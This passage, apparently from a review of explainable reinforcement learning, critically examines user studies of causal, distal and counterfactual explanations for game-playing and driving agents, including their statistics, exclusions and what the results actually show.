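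In the causal group, people who asked more questions did not score significantly higher (p = 0.33). If the explanations caused the improvement, we might expect those who read more of them to do better. The result is only weak evidence that the explanations did not cause it, because a correlation among 30 people has to be fairly strong, above about 0.36, to reach significance, and the people who asked the most questions may also have been the most confused.

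The effect of the exclusions is harder to assess, because Madumal and colleagues don't report how many people they removed from each group. They removed participants who gave gibberish or one- or two-word reasons for their predictions, and those who spent only a few seconds viewing explanations and answering questions. Because the no-explanation group had no explanations to skip, the filter could have removed careless people more often from the other groups, which would have raised those groups' averages. But this would also have helped the relevant-variable group, which scored hardly better than the no-explanation group.

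### Satisfaction and trust

Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on four items from the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues. The table shows how much higher the causal group's ratings were.

| Item | Against no explanation | Against relevant-variable |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 (p = 0.061) | 0.87 (p = 0.012) |
| Sufficient detail | 0.75 (p = 0.039) | 1.01 (p = 0.002) |
| Satisfying | 0.63 (p = 0.082) | 0.74 (p = 0.029) |
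| Understand | 0.33 (p = 0.497) | 0.40 (p = 0.316) |

Participants rated the causal explanations significantly higher than the relevant-variable ones on every item except "understand". The causal explanations were rated significantly higher than no explanation only on "sufficient detail". The comparison with no explanation is strange because that group had no explanation to rate. Its members presumably rated the clip and the short description of the scene that accompanied it. Their average ratings were still slightly higher than those of the relevant-variable group on all four items.

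The causal group predicted the agent's actions better than either baseline group but did not report significantly more understanding. Of the four rating items, "understand" is the closest to what the prediction test measures, yet it changed the least. Its ratings did rise a little, and a study with 30 people per group could easily miss a real difference of a third of a point, so we can't conclude that participants were unaware of what they had learned. But a researcher who had asked only whether people understood the agent would have found no significant effect and missed the improvement in prediction.

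Madumal and colleagues also expected that people who understood the agent better would trust it more. They found no significant differences between the groups in whether people felt confident in the agent, found it predictable or reliable, or felt safe relying on it. The paper's abstract obscures this by listing trust among the measures and then stating that causal explanations performed better on "these measures". The introduction and results section clearly state that the effect on trust was not significant.

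They suggest two reasons for the null result. People may need more interaction with an agent before they trust it, or the agent may not be a trustworthy player. The first reason is consistent with the scale's intended use, since Hoffman and colleagues designed it for people with considerable experience of a system. These participants had seen about two and a half minutes of play in the training and prediction clips, plus the clips that taught them the actions.

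The second reason undermines the hypothesis itself, because people who better understand an agent that plays badly should trust it less. An explanation could correctly raise some people's trust and lower others' while leaving the average unchanged. To detect this, the study would have needed to compare each person's trust with how well the agent played.

### Causal content and the comparison groups

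The relevant-variable group is the most informative control because its members, like those in the causal group, could ask questions, read answers and look at a graph. They scored only 0.43 points more than people who saw just the clips, so the causal group's advantage can't be due merely to having something to read or spending more time thinking about the agent.

The relevant-variable explanations were also causal in the broad sense, since "This action is likely to increase the number of units" names an effect of the action. The action influence model adds the rest of the chain, up to the agent's goal, and contrasts the action with an alternative. The study therefore supports the claim that people predicted this agent better when an explanation connected its action to its goal than when it mentioned only an immediate effect, but not the broader claim that causal explanations beat non-causal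 ones. The two groups also saw different diagrams and differently worded sentences, so the study can't separate the effect of the longer chain from the effects of the contrast, the diagrams and the wording.

Later work still has this difficulty. In *CausalXRL*, participants in the control group could look back at earlier states of the game, while those with causal models could not, so the groups differed in two ways. If the causal group did better despite this disadvantage, the result would be more convincing, but a poor result would be hard to interpret.

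### Knowledge of the game or knowledge of the agent

The causal group may have learned mainly about StarCraft II. Madumal and colleagues supplied the graph that determines which variables appear in a "why" answer, and the learned equations contribute only the values. Supply depots allow more units, and units can destroy buildings, whoever is playing. Knowing this would help a newcomer predict any sensible player, not just this agent.

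If the explanations worked as a tutorial on the game, people with more experience of StarCraft II should have scored higher, at least in the groups that received no tutorial. Madumal and colleagues, however, found no significant correlation between experience and score (p = 0.45). They attribute this to the fact that few participants had much experience and that the reduced game differed from the one they might have played.

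*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the group's follow-up paper, acknowledges the underlying criticism that the equations model the environment and not the policy, so the explanations give reasons why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. In that paper's study of 90 people, the same kind of causal explanation beat no explanation in only one of three scenarios, and on only one of two statistical tests in that scenario.

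Madumal and colleagues identify the need to supply the causal graph as a weakness of their approach. Saulières describes two methods, one by Volodin and one by Herlau and Larsen, that learn a sparse causal graph instead of relying on one drawn by hand. A learned graph would save designers work and could reveal links they had missed. It would not by itself make the explanations more specific to the agent, because even a perfectly learned graph of StarCraft II would describe the game, not the agent.

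An experiment with two agents could test whether explanations teach people about the game or about the agent. Suppose both agents play the same game with the same four actions, but one builds three supply depots before its next barracks and the other builds only one. Participants would read explanations of one agent and then predict the actions of both. If they had learned about the game, they would expect the same action from both agents in the same situation. If they had learned about the agent, they would predict the one they had read about more accurately, particularly when it had one or two depots, where the two policies differ.

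## Explaining an action by the later action it makes possible

The causal answers in the 120-participant study leave out a step. A viewer who asks why the agent built a supply depot learns that more depots lead to more units, but a depot only raises the limit on units, and the agent still has to train them. The arrow from depots to units in the action influence model is labeled "train a unit", so the answer could have included this action. In *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020) developed a new kind of explanation that names this later action.

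### Enabling and causing

The psychologist Denis Hilton and colleagues describe an opportunity chain as a sequence in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident.

In a plain causal chain, each event is enough in the circumstances to bring about the next. If the delivery robot's battery runs out, the robot stops in the corridor, and the parcel doesn't arrive. In an opportunity chain, an event makes a later action possible but isn't enough to bring it about. Charging the battery allows the robot to travel to the parcel room, but it could still stay where it is, so the delivery also depends on the robot setting off.

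The counterfactual test for a cause does not distinguish these two cases, because without the charge there would have been no delivery, and without the flat battery there would have been no failure. To see the difference, we have to keep the earlier event and change the agent's later choice. If the robot charges and then stays put, it delivers nothing. Many actions of a sequential agent are like this charge, in that they lead to reward only through a later action.

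People readily use chains of several causes when they explain everyday events. In *Causal Chaining*, Chu and Shaw (2005) asked 154 undergraduates to explain good and bad outcomes, and the students linked two or more causes more often than they gave a single immediate cause. Their explanations of accidents had some of the shortest chains. The experiment was about past events, and psychologists use "distal" for a remote cause in the past. Madumal and colleagues instead use "distal action" for the future action that depends most on the agent's current one.

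### What people wrote about StarCraft II agents

To find out whether people explain agents in this way, Madumal and colleagues recruited 30 online workers and showed them agents playing StarCraft II. Ten participants saw only the agent's behaviour, ten also read relevant-variable explanations and ten read causal ones. After each of eight new clips, participants predicted the agent's next action and explained its behaviour in their own words, giving 240 explanations in total.

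Madumal and colleagues went through the text by hand and tagged each idea with a code. They used ten codes:

| Code | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Action | An action of the agent |
| Feature | A feature of the situation, such as the number of supply depots |
| Temporal | Something about time, such as what the agent will do next |
| Objective | A short-term objective |
| Goal | The agent's overall goal |
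| Causality | An implied causal relationship |
| Quantitative | The numerical value of a feature |
| Qualitative | A feature without a number, such as "enough healthy marines" |
| Contrastive | A contrast between features, such as two depots but only one barracks |
| Uncertainty | A sign of doubt, such as "most likely" |

One explanation could receive several codes. Actions and features were the most frequent codes, followed by the temporal code. Participants also often mentioned goals. Even some participants who had not read causal explanations used causal language. One participant described a clear opportunity chain, writing that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers for attacks.

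Madumal and colleagues conclude that people frequently use opportunity chains to describe agents, but their coding supports a weaker claim because the temporal code covers any reference to time. "It will keep attacking," for example, mentions a future action without saying that anything enables it. Participants had also just predicted the agent's next action on the same page, so they were already thinking about the future. They might have written more about the past if they had been explaining a finished match. Madumal and colleagues made several passes through the text but report no measure of agreement between independent coders.

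Even a perfect count would only describe the explanations people write. The group later tested whether people understand an agent better when they receive such explanations.

### From a policy to a distal answer

The group also wanted to replace the equations in its earlier method, the action influence model. The first version of the paper gives the practical reason that the equations predicted agents' actions poorly. The expanded version, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the more fundamental reason mentioned earlier, that the equations can show why an action was a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

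The new method therefore takes its reasons from a copy of the policy. While the agent trains, a program records each state together with the action the agent took. It uses these records to train a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Madumal and colleagues limited the tree to as many endpoints as the agent has actions. For the StarCraft II agent, the result is short enough to write down:

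- With more than 18 units, attack.
- With 6 to 18 units, train another unit.
- With 5 units or fewer and more than 2 barracks, build a supply depot.
- With 5 units or fewer and 2 barracks or fewer, build a barracks.

This tree predicted the agent's actions with 97.4% accuracy, against 94.7% for the best version of the equations. The tree also did better in all five benchmark tasks, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point in a lunar-landing task to 19 points in a task where a car has to climb a hill. In the landing task, the tree mispredicted more than a quarter of the agent's actions, so explanations drawn from it would often be unfaithful.

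The second component is the hand-drawn causal graph, which the program uses to filter the variables that the tree tested on the way to the action. It keeps only those on the action's causal chain. When the agent builds a supply depot, the tree has tested the number of units and the number of barracks. The depot's chain runs from depots to units to destroyed enemies, so the program keeps the number of units and drops the number of barracks. The paper's example answer therefore cites the agent's four units and its goal.

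This filter can remove the reason for the agent's choice. When the agent has five units or fewer, the tree's choice between a depot and a barracks depends only on the number of barracks, so someone who hears only that the agent had four units can't tell which it will build. The number of barracks helps explain why the agent built a depot even though it has no bearing on what a depot does. The paper's own example inadvertently shows the problem, because its agent has four units and one barracks and builds a depot, although the tree calls for a barracks in that state.

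"Why not?" questions avoid this loss in some cases. Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a depot, and a viewer asks why it didn't build a barracks. The program shifts each threshold on the tree's path slightly until the action changes. It finds that the tree's action would have been to build a barracks if the number of barracks had been 1.99, just below the threshold of 2. Since the number of barracks is on the causal chain of the alternative action, the program keeps this variable and contrasts the actual value of 3 with 1.99.

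The third component is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. It predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions. Madumal and colleagues trained it to predict the next action on the same causal chain. The program adds the predicted action to the answer only if it belongs to the current action's chain.

The network learns what usually follows an action, while the claim that one action enables another comes from the graph. For example, an agent might always attack after training a unit, even if it doesn't need that unit to attack. Madumal and colleagues tested the tree's accuracy but don't report the network's, so we don't know how often the explanations named the wrong future action.

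### Two answers to one question

In the paper's main example, the agent has 10 units and trains another, and a viewer asks why it did not build a barracks. The two methods give different answers:

- **Causal:** It is more desirable to train a unit to have more units, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.
- **Distal:** The agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, so it is more desirable to train one to enable an attack, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

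The distal answer is more informative because it includes the later action, "attack", and the threshold of 18 units. A viewer who remembers both could predict that an agent with 12 units will train another and that one with 20 will attack. A comparable answer for the delivery robot would be that its charge was below five units and that charging enables the trip to the parcel room. The receptionist knew only the threshold and the manager knew only the goal, so each would learn the other part from this answer.

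Neither answer explains why the agent did not build a barracks. According to the tree, the agent would build one only with five units or fewer, and the paper gives 5 as the counterfactual value for this question. But the printed answer uses 18, which is where the tree separates training from attacking. The word "optimal" is also too strong, because nobody showed that attacking with 19 units is the best way to play.

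### The experiment with 90 participants

Madumal and colleagues then tested whether distal explanations help people. They used three scenarios built with StarCraft II:

- In the *adversarial* scenario, the agent builds a base and tries to destroy the enemy's, as in the 120-participant study.
- In the *rescue* scenario, the agent uses an aircraft to find a missing unit and bring it home, while an armed unit protects the aircraft.
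- In the *collaborative* scenario, the agent and the participant control separate parts of a map. They have to build a series of structures that leads to an "elite" unit, which the participant then takes to a base.

Every participant went through all three scenarios in random order and received a different treatment in each: no explanation, causal explanations or distal explanations. There were three ways of matching treatments to scenarios, with 30 people in each. Within any one scenario, the three treatments therefore went to different people.

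In each scenario, participants watched four clips of about 10 seconds and could ask "why?" and "why not?" questions. They then watched four new clips and, for each, chose one of three actions or "I don't know". They predicted what the agent would do next in the adversarial and rescue scenarios, and said what they themselves would do next in the collaborative scenario. Participants received a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer beyond ten out of twelve. Madumal and colleagues excluded 16 people who failed quality checks like those in the earlier study.

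The table shows the number of correct answers out of 120, with the share that the paper reports (it rounds down):

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 46 (0.38) | 64 (0.53) | 72 (0.60) |
| Rescue | 75 (0.62) | 86 (0.71) | 97 (0.80) |
| Collaborative | 56 (0.46) | 61 (0.50) | 98 (0.81) |

Distal explanations came first and no explanation came last in every scenario. Madumal and colleagues compared each pair with two tests. The z-test compares the shares of correct answers, and the t-test compares participants' scores. These are the p-values:

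| Comparison | Scenario | z-test | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal against no explanation | Adversarial | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| | Rescue | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| | Collaborative | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Causal against no explanation | Adversarial | 0.019 | 0.056 |
| | Rescue | 0.130 | 0.169 |
| | Collaborative | 0.518 | 0.537 |
| Distal against causal | Adversarial | 0.297 | 0.325 |
| | Rescue | 0.095 | 0.221 |
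| | Collaborative | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios but beat causal explanations only in the collaborative one. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that distal explanations improved outcomes over the three scenarios compared with both baselines.

Participants' ratings followed the same pattern. After each explained clip, participants rated the explanation on four items from the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues, and Madumal and colleagues counted how often each item received the top rating of 5. In the collaborative scenario, distal explanations received about twice as many top ratings as causal ones on all four items (for "understanding", the shares were 0.42 and 0.19). In the adversarial scenario, only the ratings for sufficient detail differed significantly (0.56 against 0.40, p = 0.014), and in the rescue scenario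 none did. Counting only top ratings ignores changes lower on the scale, such as from 2 to 4. The study did not measure trust.

### Checking the statistics

The z-tests treat the 120 answers in each cell as independent, although 30 people gave four answers each, so these tests make the results look more certain than they are. The t-tests use one score per person. The clear results hold under the t-tests, but the only significant advantage of causal explanations over no explanation is no longer significant, with p rising from 0.019 to 0.056.

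The t-tests have a smaller flaw. Their p-values match those of a paired test with 30 pairs, which suits a study in which the same people try both treatments. In this study, different people received each treatment within a scenario, so their scores could not be paired. An unpaired test would probably change the results little. With the same t-statistic, the p-value of 0.056 would become about 0.052.

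Madumal and colleagues also ran nine comparisons without correcting for their number, though they had used a Tukey correction in the 120-participant study. With a correction, the three t-tests with p below 0.001 would still be significant, and the advantage of distal explanations over no explanation in the rescue scenario would be borderline.

The paper reports the share of correct answers for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario as 0.53 in one row and 0.50 in another. The correct count is 64 out of 120, or 0.53, because recalculating the test in the row with 0.50 gives the printed test statistic of 1.085 only with that count. The 0.50 must be a typing error, and it doesn't affect any p-value.

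The first version of the paper has a different discrepancy in its counts of right, wrong and "I don't know" answers. Each row should add up to 120, but the row for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario adds up to 116, and the row for no explanation in the collaborative scenario adds up to 112. The overall tests for these scenarios used the smaller totals, while the pairwise tests divided by 120. If the 12 missing answers were never recorded, the two shares should be 0.55 and 0.50 instead of 0.53 and 0.46. None of the paper's conclusions would change.

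### What the collaborative result measures

The gap of 31 percentage points between distal and causal explanations in the collaborative scenario is by far the largest difference between two kinds of explanation in this study, and it remains after every check above. The 30 people who received distal explanations there are also unlikely to have been more able than the others. If the paper's example of a combination was one of the three it used, these same people got only 38% right in the adversarial scenario, which they saw without explanations.

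However, participants in the collaborative scenario had to choose which action of their own would best support the agent, rather than predict what the agent would do. The right answer depends on which structures the team needs next, whereas in the other two scenarios it depends on the agent's policy. Someone who has learned the order in which structures have to be built can answer correctly without knowing how the agent chooses its actions.

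A distal explanation suits this question because it gives the next action and what has to happen first. A causal explanation gives the goal and a quantity that the action increases, which may be little help in deciding what to build. This would explain why causal explanations barely improved on no explanation here (61 correct answers against 56). Madumal and colleagues don't explain the result and say that it needs further investigation.

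The result is still valuable because people who work alongside an agent need to choose their own actions well. For them, this test may be closer to the purpose of an explanation than a test of whether they can predict the agent's next move. The result supports a claim about coordination, but it shouldn't count as evidence that people formed a better mental model of the agent's policy.

In the two scenarios where participants did predict the agent, it is uncertain whether distal explanations helped more than causal ones. Across both scenarios, participants gave 169 correct answers out of 240 (70%) with distal explanations and 150 out of 240 (63%) with causal explanations. Based on the paper's t-tests, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors. It could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real improvement that the study was too small to detect.

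The experiment also doesn't show which part of a distal explanation helped. The distal group received both the name of the enabled action and a threshold from the policy, while the causal group received neither. In the collaborative scenario, the enabled action seems more likely to have helped, since the agent's thresholds wouldn't directly tell participants what to do. To separate the two, a study could give some participants only the threshold ("because it has fewer than 18 units") and others only the enabled action ("so that it can attack").

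A study could also give one group the whole decision tree. For the StarCraft II agent, the tree is four lines long and predicts almost every action. People who read it should do very well on the prediction test, perhaps better than people who had to piece the rule together from several answers. The comparison would show whether people need an explanation of each action when the policy has such a short approximation.

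### The earlier finding in a new light

The later study seems at first to weaken the case for causal explanations. They significantly improved people's predictions in the 120-participant study, but in the later study they did better than no explanation in only one of three scenarios, and only on the less reliable test.

The adversarial scenario was the closest to a repeat of the earlier experiment, and both found a gap of 15 percentage points. In the earlier experiment, people with causal explanations predicted 68% of the agent's actions correctly, against 53% for people without explanations. In the later study, the figures were 53% and 38%. The later gap was not significant on the t-test because each person made only four predictions instead of eight, which made individual scores noisier. If the true gap is 15 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about half the time.

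The lower scores in the later study also show how little people learned from the clips. Without explanations, people scored 38%, which is close enough to the 33% expected from guessing among three actions that it could be luck.

For the rescue scenario, the t-test implies a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 22 percentage points for the benefit of causal explanations. This range includes no effect and an effect as large as in the earlier study. Across the adversarial and rescue scenarios combined, people with causal explanations got 63% of predictions right and people without explanations got 50%, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. Madumal and colleagues did not report this comparison, so it is only suggestive, but it is in the same direction as the earlier finding. The non-significant results in the individual scenarios are therefore weak evidence that causal explanations have no effect.

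If causal explanations mainly teach people what a sensible player would do, they should help less when people can already work that out. People may have been able to do so in the rescue scenario, where participants predicted 62% of the actions correctly without any explanation. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that common sense may have helped these participants.

As in the earlier study, Madumal and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' experience of StarCraft II and their prediction scores (p = 0.133), but few participants in either study had much experience. In this one, they rated their experience at 1.47 out of 5 on average.

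## Counterfactual explanations: a changed situation or a changed action

A "why not?" question can have two quite different counterfactual answers. When the delivery robot reached the junction with four units of charge and turned towards the charger, someone could have asked why it didn't go straight on. Both of these answers are true:

- If the robot had had five units of charge, it would have gone straight on.
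- If the robot had gone straight on with four units, it would have run flat two segments short of the parcel room.

The first answer changes the situation and gives the action the robot would then have taken. It addresses a question about the policy: "In what situation would the agent have acted differently?" In the robot's structural causal model, we would set the charge C to 5 and compute the route A. The second answer keeps the situation and changes the action. It addresses a question mainly about the world: "What would have followed had the agent acted differently here?" We computed this counterfactual earlier by setting A to "straight on". In a longer sequence, the answer also depends on the policy, because the agent keeps choosing actions after the changed one.

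The two answers help different people. The manager knows what the robot is for but not when it charges, and he learns from the first answer that the switch comes between four and five units. The receptionist knows the threshold but thinks the robot patrols the building. She learns from the second answer that the other route would have left it stranded on the way to the parcel room, which is a clue to its purpose.

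She can use this clue only if she assumes that the robot picks the action with the better outcome. But with five units, the robot goes straight on and runs flat. She would then learn from a changed-action explanation that the detour would have delivered the parcel, and she might conclude that the robot isn't trying to deliver parcels, when in fact its threshold is outdated.

Madumal and colleagues used a causal graph to generate answers to "why not?" questions. These answers mixed both kinds of counterfactual, since they compared the agent's situation with one that favoured the other action and then named the goal. Later studies have mostly tested one kind at a time.

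### Redrawing the game screen

A battery level is easy to change, but the state of a video game may be a picture with thousands of pixels. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) developed a method that redraws the picture so that the agent would choose a different action. In their example, an agent playing Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a pill in the corner of the maze. The redrawn frame shows the same maze without the ghost, and the agent would then take that path. A viewer can infer that the agent was avoiding the ghost and hadn't missed the path.

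Given a state s and an action a′ that the agent did not choose, the method looks for a state s′ that resembles s and in which π(s′) = a′. Huber and colleagues let the agent play, sorted the frames by the action it chose, and treated the task like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras, with one category of picture for each action. They trained two neural networks against each other. The generator G redraws a frame for a target action, and the discriminator judges the result. The generator does well in training if:

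- the discriminator can't tell the new frame from a real one
- the discriminator, which has learned to predict the agent's action from a frame, predicts a′ for the new frame
- redrawing the new frame for the original action a brings back the original, so that ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁ is small.

The last condition discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action.

The agent takes no part in this training. The generator learns to satisfy the discriminator's imitation of the agent, and the real agent may act differently. When Huber and colleagues gave redrawn frames to their three Pacman agents, the agents chose the intended action in 59%, 49% and 46% of cases. With an earlier method by Olson and colleagues, Counterfactual State Explanations (CSE), the rates were 28%, 20% and 20%. If the frames in the user study were typical, about half of those from the newer method came with a false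 claim about what the agent would do.

The three agents had different rewards. One earned the game's normal points, which are highest for eating ghosts that have turned blue. Another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the third earned a small reward for every step it survived.

Online workers first played Pacman and passed a quiz on the rules. They then saw five frames for each agent and the action it chose in each one. The control group saw only these. Participants in the two counterfactual groups could also move a slider under each frame to change it into a redrawn version. To show that they understood the agent, all participants chose from a list of six objects up to two that mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point if they picked the object that the agent's reward depended on and no other object except Pacman.

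| Group | Participants | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| CSE | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

Someone who picked one object other than Pacman at random would average 0.6, so the control group learned very little from the frames alone. The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.001) and the CSE group (p = 0.038), so its members understood the agents better even though many of the redrawn frames were probably wrong. This may be because participants only needed to notice which objects kept changing, and a frame can show this even if it fails to change the agent's action.

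Huber and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. They expected the CSE frames to mislead people, so they tested whether the control group did better than the CSE group, and got p = 0.953. A value this close to 1 means that the CSE group did better. They conclude that even the CSE frames helped, but a one-tailed test in that direction would have given a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline.

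Each group started with 30 people, but seven were excluded from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual. This could not apply to the control group, so the exclusions may have left the other groups with more diligent participants. That can't explain the whole result, because the GANterfactual-RL group would still have averaged 1.27 if all seven had been included and scored zero.

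Participants then chose between pairs of agents, once for which would earn the most points and once for which would survive the longest. The GANterfactual-RL group did not choose significantly better than the control group (p = 0.852) or the CSE group (p = 0.876), and these p-values suggest it did slightly worse than both.

This task requires people to understand an agent's strategy and to know what results it produces. The agent that avoided ghosts survived for about 6,490 steps on average, against about 700 for the others, but had the lowest score (944, against 2,036 for the agent that ate blue ghosts). Huber and colleagues note that people often expect a longer life to bring more points. Someone who correctly recognised the cautious agent could therefore wrongly choose it to score points.

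Participants who saw counterfactuals were less satisfied than the control group. In the understanding task, average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.77 in the control group and 3.20 in the CSE group (p = 0.004). The GANterfactual-RL group was also clearly less satisfied (p = 0.996 for the test of whether it was more satisfied than the control group), even though it understood the agents best and the control group understood them worst. Some participants complained of visual artifacts in the redrawn frames.

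### Situations the agent could reach

A small change to a picture can produce a situation that would take the agent a long time to reach, or that the rules of its world do not allow. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, argue that a counterfactual for a sequential agent should lie a few likely actions away. Their program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose a′. It scores each sequence by

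L = αR + βF + γS

and looks for a low total. R is the number of actions. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions, which favours situations that the agent tends to get into. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent really chooses a′ at the end, which matters when the environment changes by chance. Gajcin and Dusparic call F "fidelity", but it measures how typical the path is of the agent, not how faithful the explanation is.

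The program builds a tree of possible action sequences, discards every state in which the agent would not choose a′, and returns the best remaining state. The agent would therefore choose a′ in any state the program returns, but the program may find no such state. In a small grid world, it produced a counterfactual in 75% of cases. In most of the other cases, a well-trained agent would never have taken a′.

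A reachable situation isn't always the most informative one. The delivery robot has four units of charge and can't get to five by driving. It can charge and be back at the junction five actions later, and it would then go straight on. Knowing this is useful to someone waiting for a parcel, but it doesn't reveal the threshold at which the robot's choice changes. The nearby situation with five units reveals that threshold, although the robot can't easily reach it from where it is.

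Gajcin and Dusparic compared their RACCER counterfactuals with those of GANterfactual-RL in the grid world, where an agent needs a clear line to a dragon to shoot it. The agent can walk around trees and walls or chop them down for a penalty. Of the 153 people recruited online, 121 passed the attention checks, 58 in the GANterfactual-RL group and 63 in the RACCER group. Each participant studied two agents, one that avoided penalties and one that hurried. For each agent, participants saw ten states, each with the action the agent chose and two counterfactual states, one in which it would chop and one in which it would shoot. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations.

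The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94% (one-tailed p = 0.0185). The difference is about one correct answer in 20 and would still be significant in a two-tailed test. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much either kind of counterfactual helped.

We also can't attribute the gap to reachability. When Gajcin and Dusparic checked the counterfactuals by computer, those from GANterfactual-RL led to the intended action only 58% of the time in this environment, against 100% for RACCER. People may have predicted better with RACCER because its counterfactuals were valid. GANterfactual-RL was also designed for images, not small grids. A fairer test of reachability would give both groups only valid counterfactuals and vary how many steps away they were.

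As in the Pacman study, neither group was significantly better at choosing an agent for a task. Participants had to say which of the two agents would keep costs low and which would finish quickly. The RACCER group was right 53.17% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.62% (p = 0.6509), while guessing would give 50%. Participants could predict about three quarters of the agents' actions but could hardly tell which agent would keep costs low.

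The RACCER group rated its explanations as more useful (p = 0.0057), more complete (p = 0.0095) and more detailed (p = 0.0190). The groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy, reliable or actionable they rated the explanations. Gajcin and Dusparic did not report correcting for the number of ratings, and only the result for usefulness would remain significant after a strict correction.

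### Playing out the other action

To choose between agents, people need to know what the agents' actions lead to, and a changed-action counterfactual describes this. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a method that shows these outcomes as video. At a chosen moment, the program forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it follow its own policy for seven more steps. The viewer sees this alternative next to what the agent did. Because the program runs the real agent in a simulator, no one has to guess how the agent would have continued.

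The COViz study used simulated cars on a motorway. Three agents received rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and driving in the right-most lane, but in different proportions. One agent, for example, received 8 for the right-most lane, 3 for a lane change and 1 for speed. After watching four scenes with an agent, participants had to say which of two rewards carried more weight for that agent.

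Many moments on a motorway make poor examples, because a car that is forced to change lanes can change back at once. The program therefore picked scenes in which the two paths ended in states of very different value to the agent:

importance = |V(end of the real path) − V(end of the alternative path)|

Here V is the total reward that the agent expects from a state onwards.

Amitai and colleagues compared COViz with reward decomposition, which splits the agent's expected reward for an action into its sources and shows them as bars. A tall bar for speed means that much of the agent's expected reward comes from driving fast. In the first study, they recruited 147 people and analysed data from 115, each of whom saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 of the 50 people recruited remained, and each saw all three types of explanation, each with a different agent. The table shows the share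 of correct answers.

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, participants scored higher with COViz and reward decomposition combined than with either alone (p < 0.001). In the first study, they also scored higher with the combination than with scenes without explanations (p = 0.002). COViz and reward decomposition did not differ significantly in either study (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064). Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so they had more practice by then, but the first study did not have this flaw and produced almost the same scores.

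Amitai and colleagues also claim that COViz is beneficial by itself, but the evidence for this is thin. They report no test of the difference between COViz and the scenes without explanations, which was 11 percentage points with about 30 people per group. They also describe the scores for COViz and for reward decomposition as better than random, which makes sense only if participants had more than two options for each question, such as "both equally". With two options, guessing would score 0.50, and both scores were lower than that.

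Video alone may not help much because two paths usually differ in several ways. If the real car changes lanes and ends up on the right while the alternative car stays in the middle, the viewer can't tell whether the agent chose its path for the lane change or for the right-hand lane. Amitai and colleagues attribute the difficulty with one of their agents to this correlation. Reward bars show the two reasons separately.

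The bars may account for most of the combination's success. According to the paper's description, people who saw only reward decomposition got bars for the action the agent chose, while the combined group got bars for both the chosen and the alternative action. The combined group could therefore compare the two sets of bars without needing the video. Testing whether the video added anything would require another group that saw both sets of bars but no video.

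In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last. One called the combination too confusing. In the first study, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw only the scenes gave the highest average satisfaction rating (5.4 out of 7) but had the fewest correct answers. Participants were also overconfident. Those who saw COViz rated their confidence at 4.04 out of 5 but got fewer than half of the answers right.

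### Naming what lies along the other path

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) also play out the action the agent did not take, but they describe the result in words. In one example, the user learns that the way down leads through an area affected by dangerous blue obstacles, and that going up "feels safer".

An agent's expected return for an action, known as its Q-value, is a single number that merges every source of reward. Alabdulkarim and colleagues recover the sources by training an extra model for each one while the agent learns. These models are called influence predictors. The predictor for source c learns a value U_c from the agent's own experience:

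U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ · max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward the agent received from this source on that step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. It was 0.5 for the predictors in the user study, so a reward's weight halved with each further step. Because the formula ignores the sign of the reward, a nearby danger raises the value just as a nearby goal does. When a user asks about another action, the program simulates both paths, averages each predictor's values along them and reports which path each source influences more.

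The word "safer" is questionable because the formula takes a maximum. The predictor for a danger therefore estimates how soon an agent could reach that danger if it tried. A path beside an obstacle counts as strongly influenced even if the agent would never touch the obstacle. The explanation correctly shows that danger is near, but not how likely the agent is to run into it.

To check faithfulness, Alabdulkarim and colleagues subtracted the negative influences from the positive ones and picked the action with the highest result. That action matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and 83% when at least one influence was fairly strong.

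Their user study had 81 participants. In each of three episodes, participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square on a grid with coloured shapes. After the first prediction, the program chose which shape was dangerous so that the prediction was always wrong, which gave every participant a surprise to explain. One group then read an experiential explanation, a second saw the average Q-values for both paths, a third saw a heat map of the agent's values, and a fourth learned only which way the agent had gone. The dangerous shape stayed the same in the next two episodes.

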